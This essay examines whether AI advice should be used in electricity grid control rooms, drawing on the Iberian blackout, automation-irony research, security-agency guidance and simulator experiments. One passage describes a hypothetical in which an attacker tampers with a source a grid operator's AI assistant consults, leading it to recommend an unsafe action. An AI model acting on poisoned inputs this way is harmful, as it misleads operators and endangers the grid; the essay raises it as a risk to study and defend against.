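ERCOT already uses machine learning to forecast how much energy the batteries on its grid hold and how much power large flexible customers will consume. The forecasts cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, the next day and the next week, and ERCOT updates them every hour. The main forecast averages forecasts from seven kinds of model, and a separate neural network produces another forecast for some extreme weather.

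A second ERCOT tool, still in development in August 2025, looks for abnormal market prices, most of which come from wrong data entering the program that dispatches power stations. The existing rule-based check is slow, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. Early results suggest the new tool finds the causes faster.

The same white paper lists language models that recommend emergency actions, including load shedding, only as a potential use. ERCOT identifies several obstacles. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, and it says fixing this should be its top priority. Few of its staff have training in machine learning. Cybersecurity standards limit its use of cloud computing, and engineers hesitate to trust a model whose output can't be explained.

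The wider picture is similar. CIGRE's working group surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, and chose five uses to study in depth, partly for their maturity:

- renewable energy forecasting
- dynamic security assessment, which checks whether the grid would remain stable in the moments after a fault
- alarm management and reporting
- visual inspection of equipment
- congestion management

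The survey ran from late 2022 to early 2023, so it offers little evidence about today's language models. A year later, a brief from a network of grid operators, ISON (2024), still described automated decision support as an area of "significant research scoping work". It separately listed custom assistants that answer staff questions about company policies and desk procedures.

Alarm assistants based on language models have reached the prototype stage. *Real Time Operations*, a research listing from the US-based Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), includes a tool called aLLarMa that lets staff query alarm records in ordinary language. EPRI planned to try it on real data in 2025. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations, speed up studies of new connections and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*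 (Larson, 2026). The funding shows what the government hopes for, but it is not evidence that control rooms use such tools.

GridOptions, the switching adviser in TenneT's control room, is unusual because it recommends physical actions and is in live use. But it plans for the next 24 hours, so staff have time to compare options. In an alarm flood they have only minutes, and the documented tools for that situation are mostly prototypes and proposals.

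### When advice comes too late

Some people want to go further and let AI act on its own. Kroposki's list of future control-room functions includes automation, especially in emergencies, and ERCOT expects AI-driven automation to reduce manual errors and improve real-time control. The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 shows why speed matters to this argument. It cut power to more than 50 million people in mainland Spain and Portugal, some for as long as 16 hours.

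The blackout began with high voltage. On an alternating-current grid, voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded power lines supply reactive power, and grid companies can connect large coils, called shunt reactors, to absorb it.

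Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 at 50 megawatts, even if the voltage was already too high. When plants disconnected to protect their equipment from high voltage, they stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect.

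The timeline comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the official investigation that this association of European transmission companies set up. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds detail.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators reduce exports and reconnect lines, which calms the swings but raises the voltage |
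| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points. Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe |
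| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The last link was lost 84 seconds after the voltage began to rise and 27 seconds after the first major trip. The Australian operator whom Goodwin and colleagues observed took two and a half minutes just to investigate one alarm.

Spain still had equipment that could have lowered the voltage. At 12:32, about 58% of its shunt-reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the other reactors minutes earlier, when the swings pulled the voltage down. ENTSO-E found that they couldn't reconnect them in time because they had to switch reactors by hand. If an AI assistant had recommended the right reactors at 12:32:20, the operator would have had 37 seconds to read the recommendation, check it and send the commands before the Granada transformer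 tripped. A machine with permission to act could have sent the commands at once.

AI agents already have some authority over physical equipment. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert Lee, who runs the industrial cybersecurity company, reports "some early deployments" in which agents make decisions at sites such as battery, solar and wind farms. Lee is warning about the trend, and his company sells monitoring for industrial systems. He names no sites and gives no performance figures. He says early adopters want efficiency and optimisation. An agent that decides when to charge a battery may be profitable, but its record is little evidence of how it would handle a voltage collapse.

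### What simple automation can do

One objection is that engineers can already make equipment act within seconds without AI. For example, a controller could connect a reactor whenever the voltage stays above a chosen level for three seconds. Like a relay setting, that rule is easy to test. The expert panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors and said power plants should adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the solutions as "already technologically deployable".

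Spain had too little of this automation. EPRI found that automatic switching of reactors and similar devices was not widespread there, which limited how quickly the system could respond. EPRG (2026), a set of slides from Cambridge University's energy policy research group, adds that Spain had few plants that could adjust voltage dynamically, and that some conventional generators delivered less than 75% of the required response without penalty. Solving these problems did not require a machine that could reason about the whole grid. Since the blackout, the Spanish system operator has begun to authorise renewable plants to help control voltage.

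I think the reply is strong for the last 84 seconds, but it leaves some difficulties.

Fixed rules cover only the dangers their designers foresaw. According to POWER Magazine, the automatic load-shedding schemes in Spain and Portugal worked as designed but still failed to stop the collapse. Their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. Disconnecting customers helps in that case, but it also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

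Simple automation also contributed to the cascade. Each plant's protection disconnected it according to its own rule, and some devices acted at lower voltages than the regulations allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Automatic reactors need careful settings too. In one of the two episodes of swings, the swings repeated every five seconds (0.2 hertz). A controller that reacted too quickly could have switched a reactor in and out with each swing, while one with a long delay might not have switched it in before the collapse was over.

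An AI controller could in principle take the whole network into account and coordinate these devices. But it would have to learn from past events or simulations, and the panel called this blackout the first of its kind. An AI trained on a simulator that left out the wrongly set protection devices would have expected the plants to stay connected. Neither the panel's presentation nor POWER Magazine's account offers evidence that AI would have prevented the blackout.

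The case for advice is stronger in the half hour before the collapse, when operators had time to think. They were calming the swings, and the measures they chose raised the voltage. An AI adviser could have suggested which reactors to reconnect once the swings stopped at 12:22, ten minutes before the final rise began. According to pv magazine, operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying. An ordinary display could show that gap, but AI might help with the harder task of predicting how it would change if several solar plants cut their output together. The AI would still have lacked data on small rooftop solar systems, which grid companies largely could not monitor.

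### What the case assumes

A small calculation shows how much depends on the operator's response to wrong advice. Let a be the share of incidents in which the advice is right. Let r be the operator's chance of acting correctly after right advice, and c the chance after wrong advice. The overall chance of a correct action is then

P = a × r + (1 − a) × c

Suppose an operator without advice acts correctly in 80% of difficult incidents, and right advice raises this to 95%. If wrong advice does no harm, the operator still acts correctly 80% of the time when the advice is wrong. With advice that is right 90% of the time, the operator would then act correctly in 93.5% of incidents overall. Under this assumption, even poor advice could not make the operator perform worse, which is what it means to claim that advice removes no safeguard.

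Now suppose that wrong advice misleads operators so often that c falls to 30%. P is still 88.5%, so the advice remains worth having, but it now has to be right at least 77% of the time to be better than no advice. If its accuracy fell to 70% in an unusual emergency, P would be 75.5%, and the operator would do better without it. The calculation also assumes that every mistake is equally harmful, although a wrong switching action can do far more damage than a slow but correct one.

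The case for using AI now therefore assumes that the advice is usually right, that operators usually catch it when it is wrong, and that someone can demonstrate both before a control room relies on the tool. The evidence has to come from the rare kind of incident in which supporters most want help. A year of accurate advice on ordinary days would give a good estimate of how often the advice is right on those days, but very little evidence of how often it would be right in an incident like the 84 seconds in Spain.

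## The case for keeping AI out of safety decisions

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, argue that operators become less skilled as an AI tool improves, because they lose the practice and attention they would need to correct it. The case for AI advice treats that skill as fixed, for example as an 80% chance of handling a difficult incident unaided. Security agencies object more directly that some kinds of AI invent facts, and that false information in a control room can hurt people. Both groups want to restrict what AI does in an emergency, but few in either group want to ban it from control rooms.

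### Bainbridge's argument

The classic version of the human-factors argument is a five-page paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits by a psychologist at University College London, Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. It has four premises:

1. Designers automate the work they can specify in advance, which is mostly routine, and leave operators the rest.
2. The rest consists largely of watching the automation and taking over when something goes wrong.
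3. Taking over a failing process requires more skill than running a healthy one.
4. People keep that skill only by using it, and routine work gave them the chance to use it.

The conclusion is that the better the automation works, the less prepared operators are for the cases that designers leave to them.

Bainbridge cited studies of how practice affects operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators bring the output smoothly to its new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshoot and correct. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner after taking over manual control, unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their last adjustment. Knowledge of the process fades too, and people gain it mainly by acting on the process and seeing the result.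 Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never have that experience.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. People who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to form one, but an operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. Closer watching doesn't solve this, because even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, operators can't check those decisions as they happen, so Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

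Most of this concerns machines that control a process by themselves. An operator who receives advice still practises issuing commands, but gets less practice at diagnosing the problem and choosing a remedy. Bainbridge, who covered advice only briefly, thought that people following it would react more slowly than people who worked out the actions themselves, and would get no practice in being "intelligent".

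The skills of diagnosis and choice may fade fastest. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites research in which unused mental skills decayed faster than physical ones, and a study in which airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. The paper's closest evidence on an advisory tool comes from colonoscopy, where AI points out possible growths while a doctor performs the examination. After several centres introduced the tool, the detection rate for adenomas, which can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in examinations without AI. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall.

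Gan and Gan also offer a mathematical model of why a well-run organisation might let skills decline. The organisation pays for practice so that staff can catch errors. The better its automated checker, the fewer additional errors that practice catches while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. Their numerical illustration uses assumed values, not measurements:

| | Less informative checker | More informative checker |
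|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because it lowers their expected costs. Even if detection stayed at the figures in the bottom row throughout every outage, the better checker would still catch more errors overall unless it was unavailable more than about 19% of the time. But that average offers little reassurance to a utility whose tool tends to fail in the same storm that causes the emergency.

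An organisation can preserve its staff's skill, but doing so can raise its costs. In the illustration, guaranteeing at least 50% detection during any outage adds about 15% to costs with the best checker and nothing with the weaker ones. The organisation also has to act early. If training takes four periods to have an effect and staff lose 10% of their ability each period, it has to start with 37% more ability than it needs.

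Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to concentrate on general strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. US reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. But if an AI did the diagnosing during those shifts, operators could meet the minimum and still lose their skill at it, though their annual operating test might reveal the loss.

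### Losing track of the situation

People who only supervise can also lose track of what is happening, even when their skills are intact. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) describes an automation conundrum, in which the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over successfully. She blames poor displays, lapses in vigilance and a loss of mental engagement. People are also bad at noticing the problem. Her meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little relation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they really were.

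Endsley expects AI to make this worse in two ways. People who see an AI's answer first tend to start from it, which biases their search for evidence. A language model can also express true and false claims in the same confident prose, without the cues people use to judge information, such as its source, age and any conflicts in the data. Some of her 2023 criticisms, such as AI's weakness on unfamiliar problems, have dated quickly, but the conundrum has not, because it predicts that awareness will get worse as the automation gets better.

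The evidence hardest to reconcile with this theory comes from a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Situational awareness increased with more automation, and the expected decline in handling failures did not appear.

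Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who support the theory, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the software guiding the crews never failed. A plant valve failed, and a working aid might well help people deal with that. The awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values. Each condition also had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference.

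These objections show that the experiment did not test what happens when the aid is wrong, but not that the theory holds in control rooms. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis of 18 studies lacked real operators in complex settings, and they consider the question open for such work.

### Authority without control

An operator can have the right to reject any AI recommendation and still be unable to tell which ones to reject. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, warn that formal authority may not give operators effective control during an incident. In their hypothetical example, an attacker tampers with a source that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe action, and the operator, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it because it looks consistent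 with procedure.

Operators need time to stay in control of decisions when an AI advises them. Investigating a single alarm can take minutes, so an operator who approves a recommendation in ten seconds can't have checked it as thoroughly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep receiving requests from an AI agent stop paying close attention to what they approve. Several of the paper's examples come from programmers, who usually have more time than a control-room operator in an emergency.

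How differently an operator treats right and wrong advice is a better measure of control than the right to refuse it. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, and an operator approves 98% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. About 4.6% of the approved recommendations are wrong, so the approval step has achieved very little. If the operator approved only 20% of the wrong ones, that share would fall to 1.1%. Experiments on automation bias try to measure this difference between approval rates for right and wrong advice.

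Proper checking also takes time and effort. Bainbridge mentions a study in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. This weakens the supporters' claim that a bad recommendation wastes only the time it takes to reject it, since even good recommendations take time to check.

### What the security agencies advise

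The December 2025 guidance by CISA and its partners covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology. The agencies list ten risks:

| Risk | How it could cause harm |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Attackers manipulate the data, the model or the software that runs it |
| Data quality | Poor sensor data produces a poor model, and collecting the data in one place helps attackers |
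| Model drift | The process changes and the model becomes less accurate |
| Lack of explainability | Staff can't trace the cause of an error, so recovery takes longer |
| Operator cognitive load | False alarms distract operators and lead to further mistakes |
| Regulatory compliance | The company can't produce the audit trail that a regulator may require |
| AI dependency | Operators miss what the AI misses and forget how to work without it |
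| Interoperability | The AI does not fit existing equipment and data formats |
| Complexity | Extra components make faults harder to find |
| Reliability | The AI makes a bad decision or gives operators invented information |

The entry on dependency briefly makes the human-factors argument. The entry on reliability contains the agencies' strongest judgement, that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, producing something plausible but false. They give no failure rates for either problem. The phrase "AI such as LLMs" also leaves it unclear whether the judgement covers, for example, a neural network that predicts a transformer's temperature. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies describe predictive models as typical of the operational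 side of a company and LLMs as typical of the business side, where they might work on exported data.

The agencies attach several conditions to using AI:

- Before choosing AI, a company should consider whether established technology would meet the need, as a simple display might have done at Milford Haven.
- Companies should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
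- Testing should begin on equipment built for the purpose and move on to more realistic systems. The AI should enter live operation only after sufficient testing outside it.
- Companies should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output becomes too inaccurate. Their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.
- Data should preferably flow one way, out of the operational network to the AI. An attacker who takes over the AI then has no permanent route back to the equipment.

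One-way data flow rules out an AI that operates circuit breakers, but it suits an adviser, which only needs to read data. Bad advice can still affect the plant if an operator reads a false recommendation and types in the command, because the operator then links the AI to controls that the engineers deliberately kept separate from it.

The guidance is voluntary, so companies can ignore it, but it puts the burden of proof on those who want to use AI. The US National Security Agency, which helped write the guidance, advised companies in its announcement to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

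The agencies also accept more AI than one might expect from their judgement on LLMs. Their examples of established and potential uses include AI that makes recommendations to support operators' decisions. NERC takes a similar position. The agencies and the supporters of AI advice therefore disagree mainly about when AI stops supporting a decision and starts making it. The two worked examples in the guidance don't settle this, because both concern predictive maintenance. In one, the AI is meant to warn of a generator failure 30 days ahead, which leaves staff plenty of time to question it.

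### When does information become a decision?

Suppose the alarms from the Seattle–Renton incident arrive during a storm, and the operator asks a language model what has happened. Its answer is that the meter on line 3 is broken and the grid is secure, when in fact line 3 has tripped. The operator turns to another alarm, and nobody reduces the flow before line 2 fails as well. The wrong answer led the operator to leave the grid in danger, even though the model recommended no action and sent no command.

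On a narrow reading, the operator made the safety decision, because they had the authority to act, could have checked the breakers and chose to move on. This reading is easy to apply and fits the agencies' statement that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. But it would allow almost any use of a language model short of direct control. It also fits poorly with one of the agencies' reasons for the restriction, which is that false information can reach the people who decide, as it did in the storm.

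The operator's reliance on the model's account is not enough to show that the model made the decision. Klein's research on decision-making gives some support to the broad reading, on which the model did decide because its account determined what the operator did. Whoever supplies the pattern that an operator recognises has a large influence on the action the operator chooses. But operators also rely on meters, SCADA displays and state estimation. The control system at Milford Haven showed a shut valve as open, and few people would say that the display made a safety decision.

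A more useful test is whether something would reveal an error in the model's account before the harm became irreversible. The model only informs the decision if the operator has an independent source and the time and skill to use it. Otherwise, the model in practice makes the decision, whoever issues the command. Meters usually pass this test because other meters and state estimation can expose a bad reading.

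| What the language model does | What could reveal an error in time | Role of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Finds an emergency procedure and shows the original page | The operator reads the page | Informs |
| Reports that line 3 has tripped and shows the breaker readings | The operator compares the two | Informs |
| Proposes a redispatch with ten minutes to spare | Contingency analysis on a separately maintained network model | Informs |
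| Reduces 300 alarms to five and omits the one that matters | Nothing on the operator's screen | Decides |
| Proposes load shedding with 20 seconds to act | Nothing the operator has time to consult | Decides |

Under this test, the same assistant can inform an operator on a quiet afternoon and decide for them in an alarm flood, so the line between informing and deciding is hard to write into a contract or a rule. This is also a problem for supporters, who most want the tool in emergencies, when operators have the least time for independent checks. Skill loss makes the problem worse, because operators may forget how to do those checks.

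### The cost of withholding a useful aid

Keeping a useful tool out of the control room can also hurt people, since an operator in an alarm flood may miss a critical alarm. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, want clear limits on AI in infrastructure but accept that stress and overload also impair human judgement. They would let machines act alone on tasks such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, but require human approval for high-consequence steps such as restoring service. In a large, unexpected crisis, people would set the goals and limits within which any AI worked.

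Bainbridge thought operators must have artificial assistance whenever they need to notice a rare event quickly, and she cited evidence that aids work best when the workload is high. She considered a reliable automatic response necessary for processes that can fail within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

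A ban might not keep AI out. Thapa and colleagues call AI tools that staff use without approval "shadow AI", including public chatbots used for troubleshooting or analysing incidents. An operator with no approved assistant might turn to one of these tools, which the company hasn't tested or connected to its logs.

Skill loss alone does not defeat the case for advice either. The operators in the earlier example act correctly in 80% of difficult incidents without advice. If years of reliance cut their chance of acting correctly after wrong advice from 30% to 10%, they would still act correctly in 86.5% of incidents when the advice is right 90% of the time. If the advice is right only 70% of the time, the figure falls to 69.5%, and a crew that had never relied on the tool would do better. The case for restriction is therefore strongest where there is reason to expect bad advice in unusual emergencies.

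To win the argument, supporters of AI advice would have to show that crews with the tool outperform crews without it in rare and serious incidents, including some in which the tool is wrong or stops working. Endsley recommends testing people and AI together before using AI in any safety-critical setting, and again whenever the AI changes. Supporters would also need to test crews regularly without the tool to see whether they are keeping their skills.

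Opponents would have to show that the losses seen in laboratories, cockpits and hospitals also occur among experienced control-room crews who receive advice. They would also have to show that these losses outweigh the tool's help in resolving incidents, and that practice, better displays and independent checks can't prevent the losses at a reasonable cost. Gan and Gan acknowledge that no existing evidence isolates the effect of a change in practice on people's later performance without the tool. They propose a long-term study comparing records of the work people do with repeated tests of what they can still do unaided.

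## Does AI advice improve the response to incidents?

Researchers can test whether AI advice helps by giving people the same simulated incident with and without it. In the most detailed experiment of this kind, students reacted much faster when they had advice that was mostly sound. It's less clear whether such advice leads to better outcomes, or whether it would help professionals as much.

### Faster reactions in the formaldehyde plant

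In that experiment, Mietkiewicz and colleagues gave the adviser for the simulated formaldehyde plant to 25 of their 48 volunteers, most of whom were master's students in chemical engineering. The other 23 had an alarm list and a step-by-step procedure for each alarm on screen, so the adviser had to improve on written instructions to show a benefit.

The researchers analysed timing data from 21 people in each group. They measured reaction time up to the first step of the procedure, such as switching the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual, and response time up to the corrective action, such as setting that valve to the right flow.

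| Fault | Measure | Without the aid | With the aid | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | Reaction | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
| | Response | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply fails | Reaction | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| | Response | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| Temperature control fails | Reaction | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| | Response | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

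The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the aid had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The effect size is the difference divided by the typical spread between participants, and by convention 0.8 is large. For reaction time, the effect size is about 1.7 for the pressure fault and 2.5 for the supply fault.

Reaction time can overstate the aid's benefit, however, because the aid tells people which switch to use. With the pressure fault, the aided group used the switch 169 seconds sooner than the unaided group but reached the correct flow only 80 seconds sooner, a difference that could be due to chance (effect size 0.5). With the supply fault, the aided group kept its whole lead of more than three minutes.

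The researchers also graded participants by how quickly they cleared the low-pressure alarm. The aided group did clearly better with the pressure fault, and the result for the supply fault was borderline (p = 0.05). There was no sign of a difference with the temperature fault. The researchers suggest that people's behaviour varied too widely in that more complex task. A field worker also had to make the repair, so advice in the control room could speed up only part of the response.

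Not everyone with the aid reacted quickly to the pressure fault. Their reaction times averaged 107 seconds, with a standard deviation of 131. Since no time can be below zero, at least one person must have taken about four minutes or more.

### What the volunteers understood

Speed does not show whether people understand the incident. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026), which concerns nuclear control rooms, links poor situational awareness to late diagnosis, the wrong choice of procedure and weak teamwork. Researchers mainly measure awareness in three ways:

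- They stop the simulation, hide the displays and ask about the state of the plant. This freeze-probe method tests what people know without looking, but it interrupts the incident.
- They ask questions while the simulation runs and the displays stay visible. The formaldehyde experiment used this method, known as SPAM.
- They ask people to rate their own awareness afterwards. The experiment also used a questionnaire of this kind, SART.

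SART calculates awareness as U − (D − S), where U is how well people feel they understood the situation, D is how demanding it seemed and S is how much attention they had available. Someone who gives 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for attention scores 21. If an aid makes the problem seem simpler and demand falls to 9, the score rises to 24, even though the person understands no more. An aid that hides a complication could therefore raise the score.

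In the formaldehyde experiment, none of the ten SART ratings of situation awareness differed significantly between the groups, but the overall SPAM score, which also measures situation awareness, was significantly lower with the aid (p < 0.01). Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants relied too heavily on the advice, and that those who worked through the ordinary procedure took longer but learned more about the situation.

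The wording of the questions complicates this result, because it differed for the AI system and could partly explain a lower score. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger study behind the experiment and lists the questions. Participants answered aloud, and researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5. During alarm handling, the standard question was which of two alarms to check first, and why. The version for the AI system asked what the decision support system was about. The next question, on the cause of the alarm and the planned action, also had a separate version about the AI's suggestion.

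After participants had acted, the researchers asked them all the same last question, which was what would now change in the system and why. The aided group scored significantly lower on this question too, which is the best evidence that the aid reduced awareness. They had taken the recommended step but were less able to predict its effects, and prediction is the third of Endsley's levels. In a real plant, an operator needs that prediction to notice that a remedy isn't working.

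### Less frustration, but not clearly less work

In NASA-TLX, the usual workload questionnaire, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The overall score did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59). Only the frustration rating differed significantly, and it was lower with the aid. That difference could be due to chance, because six independent comparisons at the 0.05 level have about a 26% probability of at least one false positive.

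Mietkiewicz and colleagues nonetheless describe "a noticeable reduction in workload", citing lower frustration and a lower heart rate. The difference in heart rate was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another), and the analysis did not adjust for differences in people's resting heart rates.

A later paper, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), made that adjustment using data from 41 participants. It found no significant difference in pulse, skin temperature or the skin's electrical response with the decision aid. Pupils, which widen with mental effort, were 5% to 9% smaller with the aid (p = 0.003), which the researchers interpret as a lower mental load.

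That interpretation is plausible, but pupils also respond to light, and the two groups had different material to read on their screens. Lower effort could mean that the aid removed tedious searching, or that people had stopped thinking about the process, which would fit their lower awareness scores.

### Nuclear simulators and small crews

Earlier nuclear studies also found that aids saved time. A review by Mietkiewicz and colleagues describes a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues in which graduate students acted as reactor operators. An aid that helped them find the right procedure for an abnormal event reduced decision time, errors and workload. In 2022, Kang and Lee reported faster responses and lower workload with a system that guides the first steps of an emergency response. The review gives no effect sizes, and neither study measured awareness.

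Licensed crews may respond differently from students. In Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear simulator experiment, crews' awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the main result among the students. The two experiments used different tasks, aids and measures, so experience may not explain the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every aid reduces professionals' awareness.

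Much of the other simulator work tests displays, which show information without recommending an action. *A Pilot Study Investigating the Effects of Advanced Nuclear Power Plant Control* (LeBlanc, Powers and colleagues, 2015) tried out overview screens and a good way to score performance. Before each simulated emergency, experts list the goals a crew must achieve and the actions each goal requires, weighted by importance. An observer then marks and times each one. This scoring can show whether a crew did the right things as well as how fast it acted. But the pilot had only two participants, both former navy reactor operators, and the trainer filled the third position. It produced only lessons about the method.

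Studies in this field often test only one crew. In 2017, Idaho National Laboratory used a single three-person crew to compare three versions of a turbine control system. In *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, Anokhin and Ivkin had six licensed operators use a new display for four months on a full simulator of the Leningrad nuclear plant. People can form habits in four months, but the study evaluated a display, so it can't show how habits form around advice.

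### A recommender for grid operators

The closest test of AI advice on a power grid comes from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of ACAT, a neural network that recommends actions when contingency analysis predicts that the grid will break a limit. One participant solved seven scenarios on a simulated 118-node network, once with ACAT and at least once without it.

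The pilot's only participant was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three. One of the three faster times is weak evidence for ACAT, because the participant remembered the answer and entered it at once. In the other six scenarios, the average time was 544 seconds with ACAT and 467 without it. ACAT had no statistically significant effect on time (p = 0.69), though a pilot with one participant could have detected only a very large effect.

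Two scenarios show why time alone is a poor measure of success. In one, the participant took longer with ACAT (918 seconds, compared with 468 without it) but changed the grid only about half as much, by the researchers' scoring. Smaller changes cost less and put less strain on equipment. In the other, the participant finished faster with ACAT (148 seconds, compared with 289) but left the grid further outside its limits. The plan had worked in the test simulation, but the participant then dropped one switching step, confident that the grid didn't need it.

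Some of ACAT's faults were easy to fix. For example, it identified places on the network by number, while operators know them by name, so the participant had to translate each recommendation. More seriously, it recommended load shedding (disconnecting customers) too often and never suggested switching lines or starting idle power stations. The participant solved every scenario without load shedding. The laboratory classed ACAT as an early-stage tool, so its results are weak evidence of how a mature product would perform.

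More recent work with professional grid operators has improved the methods but has not compared people with and without AI advice. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes training at the same laboratory for operators from four utilities. The trainer asked them what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, and rated their answers from 1 to 5. These ratings missed part of the operators' thinking because the operators quickly moved on to planning what to do.

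Fallon's team therefore plans to record which displays operators open after an event and compare the list with an ideal one. The first score is

content accuracy = shared steps / (shared + extra + missing steps)

Suppose the ideal sequence is alarm summary, network diagram, line loadings, contingency analysis, and an operator opens the alarm summary, line loadings, network diagram and market screen. The two sequences share three of the five different steps they contain, so the score is 3/5. A separate score for order would be 2/3, because at most two of the three shared steps follow the ideal order. In a trial of AI advice, researchers could use such records to identify operators who read the recommendation and stopped opening the displays they needed to check it.

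The eye tracking by Goodwin and colleagues provides a baseline for this kind of measurement in the Australian grid control rooms, but it did not test an AI adviser. It covered two operators, who also filled in the SART and NASA-TLX questionnaires, and it led to 25 guidelines for control-room displays. In one three-minute period, the two operators looked at the same workstation but used different applications at different times. Such differences between individuals make small trials hard to interpret, since one unusually quick operator can change a group's average.

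### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

An AI aid can also help by making information easier to find, without recommending anything. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts and filters in an online experiment with 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries. Both groups had the same factory data, and the chatbot, built on GPT-4o, retrieved its answers from that data. Each person completed three increasingly complex tasks, starting with finding the day with the lowest consumption.

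| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Complex | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

Participants were clearly faster with the chatbot than with the dashboard only in the simple task. Overall, the two did not differ significantly in accuracy (76% with the chatbot, 73% with the dashboard) or time. Participants reported a lower workload with the chatbot, by 1.7 units on the study's statistical scale in the simple task and 0.8 in the complex one. The estimate for the complex task is clearly above zero (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.3), although the discussion section describes the workload advantage as disappearing.

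Figliè and colleagues think the chatbot's advantage shrank because its answers arrive one after another. In a complex task, people have to remember earlier answers and compare them, while a dashboard keeps the figures in view. Since everyone did the tasks in the same order, practice with the dashboard could also explain part of the change. A newer model than the GPT-4o used in the study might have been more accurate, but people would still have to compare several figures.

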